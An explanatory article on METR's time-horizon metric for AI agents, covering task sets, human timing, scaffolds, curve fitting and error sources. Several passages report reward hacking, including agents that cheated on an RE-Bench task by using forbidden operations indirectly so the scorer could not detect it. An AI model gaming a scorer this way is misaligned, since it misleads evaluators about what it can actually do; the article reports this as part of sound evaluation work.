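# Task length as a measure of what AI agents can do, and what it means for delegating work to them

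## What a time horizon measures and why task length was chosen

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. If asked to fix a bug in a program, for example, it might open the files, run the program, read the error message, change a line and run the program again. A language model by itself only produces text, so an agent also needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs its loop of steps. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and usually report the score as a percentage. In March 2025 the evaluation organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) introduced the time horizon, which converts such results into a length of time.

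An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which researchers predict it will succeed at a stated rate, such as 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person who is new to the project would need. METR predicts the success rate at each length by fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures. Longer tasks are harder on average, so the predicted rate falls as length grows, and an agent's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon. A horizon given without a rate is a 50% horizon. For the best public models, it was about an hour in March 2025 and, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, roughly 12 hours in February 2026, with very wide error bars. Later that year, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was fast and that the models' abilities were getting harder to measure.

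*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the measure, includes a multiple-choice question that takes a person three seconds. It asks which of four files, run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md, is a shell script. A task of just under an hour is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing stock trades about thirtyfold by writing custom code for a graphics processor, without breaking any of the program's existing features. Kwa and colleagues estimate that a task has to take around an hour before it could stand alone as a project with some economic value.

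An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task, and on some tasks it succeeds in some attempts and fails in others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also depends on the scaffold the model runs in. METR tests scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks before the main test, and the same model in a worse scaffold would presumably have a shorter horizon.

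### Why exam scores were not enough

By early 2025, AI models' test scores had become hard to reconcile with their practical usefulness. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the post that accompanied the paper, noted that models outperformed experts on most exam-style problems at a fraction of the cost. Yet no agent could reliably do the fairly low-skill computer work of a remote executive assistant.

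Kwa and colleagues complained that benchmark tasks are often artificial, and that benchmark makers often select questions that current models get wrong, which biases any comparison with people. (HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, both filtered their questions against the best models of the day.) Their most serious complaint was that benchmarks make it hard to compare models over time. Models reach the top of each new benchmark sooner than they did the last, and after that the benchmark no longer separates a good model from a better one. There is also no way to convert a score on one benchmark into a score on another. A test that GPT-2, a model from 2019, could partly pass is trivial for a model from 2025, and a test that challenges the 2025 model is far too hard for GPT-2. A percentage also doesn't measure an amount of work, so a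 manager who learns that a model has improved from 60% to 75% on a benchmark can't tell which jobs to hand over as a result.

Measuring tasks by human time avoids much of this problem. It puts a three-second question and an eight-hour project on the same scale, so Kwa and colleagues could plot GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, on the same chart as OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes. However, equal multiples of human time need not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

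METR's researchers thought that agents had more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than they had with any single step. Their data fit this explanation reasonably well. The models of early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that take people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than a tenth of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours. Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed runs. They attributed 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 to repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for the later o1, though o1 was failing at harder tasks. Someone who cannot notice a mistake and change course may complete many short tasks and still fail at a long one. If agents have the same problem, an exam is a poor guide to how well they will do a job, because it consists of many short tasks.

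*Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) asked why people were still writing their own emails if agents could do hour-long tasks, given that most emails take much less than an hour. After looking through a year's correspondence, Ho concluded that a model could write reasonable prose but lacked the earlier conversations that a reply depended on and did not know what Ho would want to say. METR designed its tasks to need no such background. The tasks also come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a different field can give a very different horizon. Ho cites Tamay Besiroglu's argument that the same method, applied to chess, would have given the machines of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. Those figures rely on a speculative conversion of chess ratings into time, but even if they are wrong, a horizon applies only to a particular kind of task.

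### From t-AGI to the 2025 paper

The idea of grading AI by human time is older than METR's paper. Kwa and colleagues credit the AI researcher Richard Ngo with proposing it in 2023, and mention similar concepts in 2020 reports by Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra. Ngo wanted to stop treating artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what a skilled person can, as a threshold that a system has either crossed or not. He instead graded systems by a length of time, t. A "t-AGI" outperforms the majority of specialists at most kinds of mental work when each specialist has time t to finish. A one-second AGI would have to beat people at tasks like recognising objects and answering trivia questions, a one-hour AGI at tasks like sitting exams and writing short articles, and a one-month AGI at tasks like writing a large piece of software or founding a company. Ngo expected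 longer tasks to be harder for AI because staying coherent over a long stretch is difficult even for people, and because a language model drifts further from anything in its training data the longer a task goes on.

METR kept t-AGI's use of human working time but changed most of the rest. Its test is much narrower, but has the large advantage that it can be run, whereas nobody has a practical way to test whether a system beats most experts at most cognitive tasks. Kwa and colleagues took 170 software and research tasks and paid skilled people to attempt most of them to find out how long each one takes. An agent has to reach a fixed standard on each task rather than beat a person. Human performance is used only to set the task's length and choose that standard.

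The paper uses a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, as a milestone. Kwa and colleagues chose it partly because Ngo had written that a one-month AGI would outperform people at founding startups and making new scientific discoveries. They also chose it because new employees take about a month to settle in and start producing value. An agent with a one-month horizon might pick up the background to a job as a new colleague does. Ho kept writing emails by hand because agents lacked that background. Kwa and colleagues add that a one-month horizon on software tasks is not the same as one-month AGI.

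### Human time, running time and unattended runs

Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. "Serial" means one step after another, as a single person works. The horizon is measured in human time, which is a property of the task. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can work by itself for 12 hours, as METR explains in its list of frequently asked questions. Running time is how long the agent itself works on the task by the clock. An unattended run is a stretch of agent work with no human feedback or intervention, and its length depends as much on the user's habits and the agent's permissions as on the agent's ability.

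Suppose an agent completes a task that takes a person two hours. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but it does not publish exact running times because they vary so much with the setup and the company serving the model. If this agent were five times as fast as a person, it would finish in 24 minutes. A person would spend the two hours looking things up, writing a first version and fixing it, whereas an agent often writes the code in one go, has less to look up and produces text faster. The run counts as a success on a two-hour task, and the 24 minutes do not affect the time horizon.

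Now suppose the user queues twenty such tasks, all unrelated, and goes home. The agent works through them in eight hours. That is an unattended run of eight hours, and the tasks would have taken a person forty. But it is not evidence of an eight-hour horizon, let alone a forty-hour one, because no task was longer than two hours. If the agent's horizon is two hours, about ten of the twenty tasks will have failed by morning, and somebody will have to find out which. An unattended run can also be shorter than the horizon. An agent that stops after ten minutes to ask whether it may install a package has had an unattended run of ten minutes, however long the task is. A long run may also be a bad sign, since an agent can keep repeating a failing command until it hits a limit.

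Public discussion mostly ignores these distinctions. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes METR's chart of horizons over time as a Rorschach test, which optimists cite as proof that AGI is close and fearful people cite as proof that catastrophe is close. The chart measures neither the likelihood of an AI takeover nor the number of jobs AI can displace.

### What counts as one long task

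METR defines a task as a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. Searching ten million words of text for one fact isn't a long task either, because in both cases many people, or many copies of an AI, could divide the work without needing to communicate. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

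Longer tasks seem to be easier to split among several people. Cotra, who had joined METR by 2026, starts with the example of an hour spent on one failing test. Nobody would have one person read the error message and another change the line of code, because the right next action depends on everything that came before it. A simple browser game, about eight hours' work, has separate parts, but the game logic depends on how the graphics work, so the quickest way to finish is probably for one person to spend a day on it. In a month-long project such as an online shop, several people can build the checkout page and the inventory panel at the same time, and a written design helps them. Projects that take years of labour can nearly always be split. Cotra suspects that many large software projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each, much as a school maths test with a hundred questions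 is a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each.

If that were wholly true, time horizons longer than a few weeks would mean little. Agents that consistently finished 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some dividing up the work and others doing it. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a large project benefit from a sense of the whole that their written tickets don't capture. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that can be done without that sense might itself be a two-month task. Ho makes a similar objection using very short tasks. If splitting took no effort, an AI that could do every one-second task could run the entire economy. This is absurd, because the pieces depend on context, and when the whole fails it is hard to tell which piece caused the failure. Task length is therefore informative to the extent that splitting tasks is hard,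 and nobody yet knows how hard it is for month-long work. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty instead by the calendar time a large team would need. By that measure, the thousand maths problems would take about an hour, given a thousand mathematicians.

Task length matters to people who delegate work because every handover takes their time and attention. Splitting forty hours of work into half-hour pieces means eighty handovers, each of which requires someone to write instructions, supply background and check the result. Splitting it into eight-hour pieces means five. Longer tasks also include different kinds of work. The writer Benjamin Todd argues that most valuable work isn't made up of well-defined, hour-long tasks, because people have to figure out what needs doing, coordinate with colleagues and keep a project going for weeks. An agent that can only do short,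 well-specified pieces leaves all of that to them. However, longer tasks save less attention than the number of handovers suggests. METR warns that a horizon of X hours does not mean people can delegate every task shorter than X, and that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more human labour.

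## Choosing the tasks and timing the humans

To compute a horizon, METR needs a set of tasks for agents to attempt and a human time for each task. Both take a lot of work to produce. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, says the team did only as much of this work as it needed for a reasonably solid result. That left it with few long tasks and few human timings per task.

### Three sources of tasks

Kwa and colleagues assembled the first task set, TH1.0 (Time Horizon 1.0), from three collections with 170 tasks in all.

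The shortest tasks are the 66 Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), which take a person one to 30 seconds. In one, the person is given a list of four files, including credentials.txt and main.py, and picks the one most likely to contain a password. In others, they choose which team in a company should look into an alert, or fill a gap in a line of code. METR wrote SWAA because GPT-3, a model from 2020, scored zero on everything longer, so METR could not use the other two collections to tell the early models apart. The writers produced 71 tasks without seeing how any model did on them, then dropped the ones that more than one baseliner failed. Baseliners are people paid to attempt tasks so that METR can time them. Kwa considers SWAA lower in quality than some existing sets of easy questions, but he says it hardly matters for the trend whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

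Another 97 tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take between one minute and 30 hours. In one nine-minute task, the worker has to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. Each task consists of written instructions, starting files and a program that scores the result. METR wanted the tasks to require skills that employers pay for, rather than to be as hard as possible, and it expects that people with a few years' experience in the field could do most of them.

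RE-Bench contributes seven research problems in machine learning, each rated at eight hours. In one, the worker gets a language model whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, have been shuffled, and has to restore as much of the model's performance as possible. The work has no set end point, and a better repair gets a better score.

The three collections have few tasks of certain lengths. Most SWAA tasks take 2 to 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, so horizons in between are hard to measure. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR also had only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, where the best agents' horizons were in 2025. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could have raised its model's horizon by training it on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

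### What METR accepts as a task

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check.

A self-contained task comes with everything a competent outsider needs, apart from what anyone can look up. Ordinary bug fixes often aren't self-contained. A program's maintainer may remember similar bugs and know whether the company wants a quick patch or a thorough repair, but the written request doesn't include this information. METR's tasks aren't perfectly self-contained either. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, another analysis of the data, mentions tasks that depend on websites, which can change after METR has timed people on the tasks.

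A well-specified task leaves little doubt about what counts as success, though it can still require common sense. One task asks for the tallest building in the world in 1972. In one run, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, searched only among buildings completed in 1972, although the question was plainly about all buildings standing that year. METR treated this as the agent's mistake.

Automatic scoring makes it practical to run many agents several times on every task, but it requires answers in a fixed format, which leaves less room for open-ended work and judgment. Some scoring programs return only pass or fail. Others return a number, and METR sets a passing threshold. For HCAST, the threshold is the target score that the baseliners also had to reach. For RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for about eight hours.

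Kwa and colleagues had a person complete every task at least once, to confirm that it was possible with the instructions given. They excluded many of these trial runs from the timings because METR's own staff did them or the conditions were looser. They also included very few tasks in which a single mistake means failure, partly to keep down the cost of timing people. None of the tasks involves working with or against others. METR's tasks are therefore tidier than most paid work, and agents do worse in messier conditions.

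METR's researchers mainly write tasks that current models cannot do but that models might manage in a year or two. Choosing tasks by difficulty in this way could introduce a bias like the one they criticised in other benchmarks. They try to be equally fair to people and agents, but Kwa accepts that the selection could still favour one or the other.

METR keeps most tasks secret so that companies don't train models on them. About 15% are public. Alexander Barry, writing for METR (2026), recalculated the horizons without the public tasks and found that most changed by only 5–10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, whose horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the difference came from a few RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic, which makes the model, told METR it had not trained on any public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other optimisation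 problems. Barry suspects the drop simply shows how much a handful of tasks can affect one model's result.

### From TH1.0 to TH1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced TH1.0 with a larger set of tasks, TH1.1. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15, and revised 53 of those it kept. Of the revised tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human time, and 13 got both. METR removed or revised tasks mainly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring programs contained errors, or the tasks were easy to reward-hack, meaning an agent could score well without doing what the task asked.

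| | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA tasks | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST tasks | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench tasks | 7 | 5 |
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more with measured human times | 6 | 5 |

The new tasks changed the scores of existing models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR also switched the software it uses to run the tests, but it attributes most of the changes to the new task set and to random variation between runs. It had no strict rule for choosing which tasks to add, and it thinks the new ones probably differ slightly in difficulty from old ones that take humans the same time. Horizons measured on TH1.1 and TH1.0 are therefore not quite comparable, so it is safer to compare models using results from the same set.

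The larger set narrowed the uncertainty about strong models, but its tasks do not extend far beyond what those models can do. No task in TH1.1 is longer than about 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### How METR times people

Most baseliners are contractors with professional experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have worked in their field for about five years on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They get the same instructions as the agents and work in the same computing environment. METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

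For HCAST, METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. It recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could check for cheating, and threw out attempts that used forbidden AI tools. For RE-Bench, METR gave people eight hours and measured the best score they could get, rather than how long they took to reach a target score. They were allowed to use AI tools, which may have raised the standard that agents have to meet.

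SWAA required a different method because the usual setup adds seconds or even tens of seconds to each timing, which is too much for a two-second question. METR employees answered the questions in a custom web application. The timer started after they read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. Three or four people attempted each question.

TH1.0 uses more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at SWAA tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. The latter attempts were made by skilled professionals, and METR chose the tasks partly because such people should be able to do them.

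### Averaging the times

The human time for a task is usually the geometric mean of the times people took on successful attempts. The geometric mean of n times is the nth root of their product, so for three times it is the cube root.

Suppose four baseliners attempt a task. Three succeed, after one, two and four hours, and the fourth gives up after eight. METR ignores the failed attempt and takes the geometric mean of the three successful times, which is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, so it records the task as a two-hour task. The ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes.

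METR uses the geometric mean because people's times on the same task tend to differ by multiples. If one person takes half the typical time and another takes twice as long, the geometric mean treats them as equally far from the middle, while an ordinary average gives more weight to the slower person. Kwa and colleagues found that geometric means also predict agents' success better. Using ordinary averages would increase the measured task lengths by about 25%, and horizons would grow with them.

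Ignoring failures is harder to justify. In the example, the fourth person would have needed more than eight hours, which suggests that the task is harder than the three successes imply. Even if METR counted the failure as a success at exactly eight hours, the geometric mean would rise to about 2 hours 50 minutes. A better method is survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It would treat the failure as evidence that this person needed at least eight hours. If the person had instead quit after ten minutes, the failure would add almost no information about the task's length.

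Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for using only successful attempts. They would have needed far more attempts to estimate how people's chance of success on each task rises with time. They also thought that many people failed for reasons that do not apply to an agent, such as boredom, an interruption or a lack of expertise in the field. The pay scheme made this worse, because baseliners could often earn more by guessing quickly or by giving up on a difficult task and moving to an easier one.

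These are good reasons to distrust the failures, but leaving them out still biases the results. The people who succeed at a hard task are likely to be those who found it easiest, so their times underestimate how long a typical baseliner would need. The bias is greatest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. As a check, Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, using the same method as for agents. It came to about an hour and a half, although METR was paying people to work for up to eight hours. They attribute much of the gap to the pay scheme and do not consider the figure a fair comparison with agents.

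### How far off the times may be

Many tasks have no usable timings, either because nobody attempted them or because too few people succeeded. A METR researcher then estimates the human time, sometimes with advice from an expert. According to Fithian, 29% of the tasks in TH1.1 have estimated times. The share is much higher among long tasks, since METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The horizons of the strongest agents depend heavily on those long tasks, which is one reason Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

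Barry used tasks with several successful attempts to find out how much individual times vary. He concluded that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, so a person attempting a two-hour task would usually take between 40 minutes and six hours. If the errors are independent, the mean of four successful attempts would be within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length 80% of the time. For tasks that were estimated first and timed later, Barry found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. A task estimated at 16 hours could therefore easily take four hours or 64.

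Errors of this size are unlikely to cancel out among the longest tasks, because tasks whose times are overestimated are more likely to end up in that group. METR therefore thinks most of its longest tasks probably take less time than recorded, which would make the best agents' horizons too long. Barry tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the data and extrapolating from its effect back to data with no noise. The correction reduced the best agents' horizons by about 30%, but he could not rule out anything between no reduction and 60%. When he instead capped every task at eight hours, the horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%.

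This bias has the opposite effect to ignoring failures, which makes long tasks look too short. Nobody knows which bias is larger. If no attempt at a long task succeeded, the researcher's estimate may be too high or too low.

The times also depend on who the baseliners are. Kwa notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. More importantly, baseliners start with almost no knowledge of the project, while employees usually know theirs well. Kwa and colleagues tested this effect on a few real problems from one of METR's code repositories. In one, a program crashed because it tried to save a chart in a folder that did not exist. Someone who maintained the code fixed it in 5 minutes, and a baseliner took 81. In another, adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer less than 5 minutes and a baseliner 93. Across the problems they compared, baseliners took 5 to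 18 times as long as maintainers.

Agents' results in this small test were more consistent with the baseliners' times than with the maintainers'. This supports METR's choice of outsiders to set the scale, but it also makes horizons easy to misread. A team leader who hears that an agent has a two-hour horizon may think of jobs that take the team two hours, when it refers to jobs that take a newcomer two hours. If the gap in this test were typical, an experienced colleague might do the newcomer's two-hour job in 7 to 24 minutes. The gap is probably smaller for METR's own tasks, which need little knowledge of any particular project.

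On short tasks, part of the recorded time has little to do with the work itself. In recordings of 50 attempts, Kwa and colleagues saw that people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across all the recordings, people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of half-forgotten details, such as how to set up a particular kind of network connection. This may help explain why Fithian found the step from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one so easy. A 20-minute task may have longer instructions than a 5-minute one without being much harder for an agent, which reads almost instantly.

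### What the errors do to the horizons

METR's standard calculation treats each task's human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons while allowing for failed attempts, averages of only a few timings, and researchers' guesses.

Including failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, because the tasks counted as longer while the agents' successes and failures stayed the same. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times made the error bars around the horizons 14% wider. A systematic error in those times would have a larger effect. If they were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. An agent with a recorded horizon of ten hours could then have a horizon anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours, depending on whose speed is used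 to measure task length.

The doubling time, the number of months the best measured horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because an error that multiplies every task's time by the same factor changes every horizon but not the growth rate. If one agent has a horizon of one hour and a later agent has a horizon of two, multiplying both by 2.3 gives 2.3 hours and 4.6 hours, and the second is still twice the first.

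An error that grows with task length is more troublesome, and ErnestScribbler identifies a possible one, which is that METR may have had stronger baseliners on its harder tasks. Suppose average engineers did the one-hour tasks, while engineers who work twice as fast did the eight-hour tasks. An average engineer would need 16 hours for those eight-hour tasks. If the best horizon went from one hour to a recorded eight hours in a year, it would appear to have doubled three times, or once every four months. Measured by the average engineer's time, it would have doubled four times, or once every three months. The available data could not test for this error, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check it.

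Something similar happened with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software. It includes estimates of how long each problem would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that their contractors took longer than estimated on the easiest problems. The low estimates made weaker models' horizons too short, so later progress looked faster. Horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks, and the low estimates may explain part of the difference.

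Kwa argues that errors linked to task length would not change METR's long-run doubling time much, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. That is about 13 doublings, so if the longest tasks were wrong by a factor of two relative to the shortest, the growth rate over the whole range would be wrong by only about 8%. Recent growth is less certain, because the best horizon rose by only about three and a half doublings between March 2025 and February 2026, and an error of one doubling would be more than a quarter of that. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with a related warning that, because most of the longer tasks lack measured times, a consistent mistake in the estimates could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

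### Tasks too long to time

By 2026 METR needed longer tasks because the best agents could do most of those in TH1.1. In November Kinniment and colleagues introduced a new set, TH2, which uses difficulty estimates as well as baselines. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the update as adding tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended tasks that require judgment.

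METR probably estimated some of these times because long tasks are hard to time. To get three successful timings of a 100-hour task, it would have to pay for at least 300 hours of work, more than a tenth of the total for all the timings in TH1.0. If half of the attempts failed, as they did in HCAST and RE-Bench, it would have to pay for about 600 hours. Few skilled people are likely to be free for a 100-hour job, and some would give up partway through.

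For its earlier task sets, METR based its estimates on how long baseliners had taken on similar tasks and on trial runs completed under looser conditions. Researchers could also ask an expert in the field. These methods become less reliable as tasks get longer, because there are fewer similar tasks with measured times and fewer completed trial runs. If estimates for very long tasks are no more accurate than those in TH1.1, a task estimated at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160.

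Researchers can also estimate a task's difficulty from the agents' results, without timing anyone. Fithian applied item-response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, to the tasks in TH1.1. These methods estimate the agents' ability and the tasks' difficulty together, so a task counts as hard if only the strongest agents complete it. The resulting scale has no units, so researchers have to compare it with human times to express it in hours. For TH1.1, the two agree fairly well except between 2 and 30 minutes. But the method can't distinguish a task slightly beyond the best agent from one far beyond it, since every agent fails at both. It also can't show how many hours of human work a very long task represents unless someone has measured human times on tasks of similar difficulty.

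## Running the agents and computing the horizon

Once METR has tasks and knows how long humans take to complete them, it runs the agent on the tasks and converts its successes and failures into a horizon. The roughly 1,000 runs for one model could in theory finish in about a day, but METR says a measurement takes at least one to two weeks because the testing software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and people have to review the results.

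### Choosing a scaffold

Researchers first use the practice tasks, known as the development set, to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability, such as commands in a format the scaffold can't read. They may pick a general-purpose scaffold or an AI company's own, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. If they tuned the scaffold on the test tasks, they might fit it to the quirks of those tasks, which would raise the horizon without making the agent more useful.

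For most models in the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues used a simple loop. The model proposes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback, so the team gave them more elaborate scaffolds. In o1's scaffold, Triframe, the model writes a plan and then suggests six commands, three based on the plan and three not. The model scores each command twice, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average score.

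This kind of work can greatly affect a model's results. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time on o1, about as much on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and little on the other models. They therefore regard their results as a reasonable lower bound on what the models could do. Uneven effort can also make one model look better than another of equal ability.

Some evidence on the size of the effect comes from METR's comparison of five models on the TH1.0 tasks under its old and new testing systems. In January 2026, METR moved from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute, and the scaffolds changed too.

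| Model | Horizon under Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon under Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better under Vivaria, so METR thinks both were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third, but METR found no statistically significant difference in its task scores, so a change of that size can apparently come from chance alone.

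### Runs, limits and review

In the main test, the agent attempts each task six times, starting afresh each time. (Kwa and colleagues used about eight attempts.) Fewer attempts make the result noisier but do not bias it up or down. Extra attempts also help less than one might expect, because an agent tends to pass a given task either every time or never. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen found that for 83% of pairs of an AI and a task, all attempts had the same outcome. The figure would be about 60% if attempts were independent and succeeded at the rate METR's curve predicts. A new task therefore usually adds more information than another attempt at an old one.

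Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If these limits are too tight, the agent runs out of time or tokens before finishing tasks it could have completed, and its measured horizon is too short. Kwa and colleagues found that every model did better with more tokens, but most stopped improving far below the limit. METR also checks after each test whether the model had enough tokens.

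A larger budget could still raise horizons if the scaffold used it better, for example by making several attempts and submitting the best. There was room to spend more, since more than 80% of successful runs in the 2025 paper cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have cost at about $144 an hour.

METR then looks for reward hacking. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them and decide whether to change their scores. A missed hack counts as a success and makes the horizon too long, while overly strict reviewing makes it too short. Individual decisions can matter because TH1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Rescoring all six runs of one such task changes the agent's average success rate on those 31 tasks by about three percentage points.

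One RE-Bench task asks the agent to build a language model without certain programming operations. Agents sometimes cheated by using those operations indirectly, which the scoring program could not detect. Kwa and colleagues say this had no meaningful effect on their results.

Scoring each run as pass or fail also affects the horizon, because an agent that gets most of the way to the threshold gets no credit. When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from just under an hour to nearly two hours. They considered the higher figure an overstatement, because on most tasks it is easier to average a score of 50% than to match the human standard half the time.

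### Fitting the curve

METR now has a success rate and a human time for every task. It assumes that the agent's probability of success, p, depends on the human time t as follows:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β (beta) is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, t/h is 1, so p is one half. The odds of failure (the probability of failure divided by the probability of success) are (t/h)^β, so each doubling of task length multiplies them by 2^β. The larger β is, the more abruptly the agent goes from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing as tasks get longer.

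The horizon at any other success rate follows from rearranging the formula:

1/p = 1 + (t/h)^β

(t/h)^β = 1/p − 1

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For a success rate of 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). This is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, half if β is 2, and a sixteenth if β is 0.5.

GPT-5 is a convenient example, though its score is now dated. METR measured its 50% horizon at 137 minutes in August 2025, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. The ratio, 25/137, is about 0.182, so (1/4)^(1/β) = 0.182. Taking logarithms gives β = ln(0.25) / ln(0.182), or about 0.81. Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies GPT-5's odds of failure by about 1.75. The curve predicts success on 98% of one-minute tasks, 66% of one-hour tasks and just over a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

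The predicted success rates are averages over tasks of a given length. GPT-5's predicted rate falls only from about 58% for 90-minute tasks to about 44% for three-hour tasks, although it either always passed or always failed most of the tasks in that range.

METR has no theory of why agents should follow this curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to mathematical programming problems, describes the curve as a convenient form rather than an explanation of how a model's reasoning degrades as problems get harder. It also tries a curve in which the success rate decays exponentially with the time a human needs. Both curves rank the models in much the same order and give similar horizons.

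METR estimates h and β by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the agent's actual results most probable. It fits each agent separately, so testing a new agent does not change the other agents' horizons. In standard item-response theory, by contrast, a new agent's results can change the estimated difficulty of the tasks, and therefore every agent's score.

METR also gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other. It groups tasks into families, such as making crossword puzzles of different sizes, because an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the rest. Each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks. Without this rule, a large family of tasks that AI happened to be good at could lengthen every agent's horizon, but dropping the rule changes horizons by less than 10%.

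### Measuring the uncertainty

METR calculates its error bars with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing data to estimate how much a result might have differed with other data. METR first draws task families at random, with replacement, so some families appear several times and others not at all. It then draws tasks from each chosen family and attempts from each chosen task, fits the curve to this new dataset, and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated the procedure 10,000 times. The 95% interval is the range that remains after removing the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of the results.

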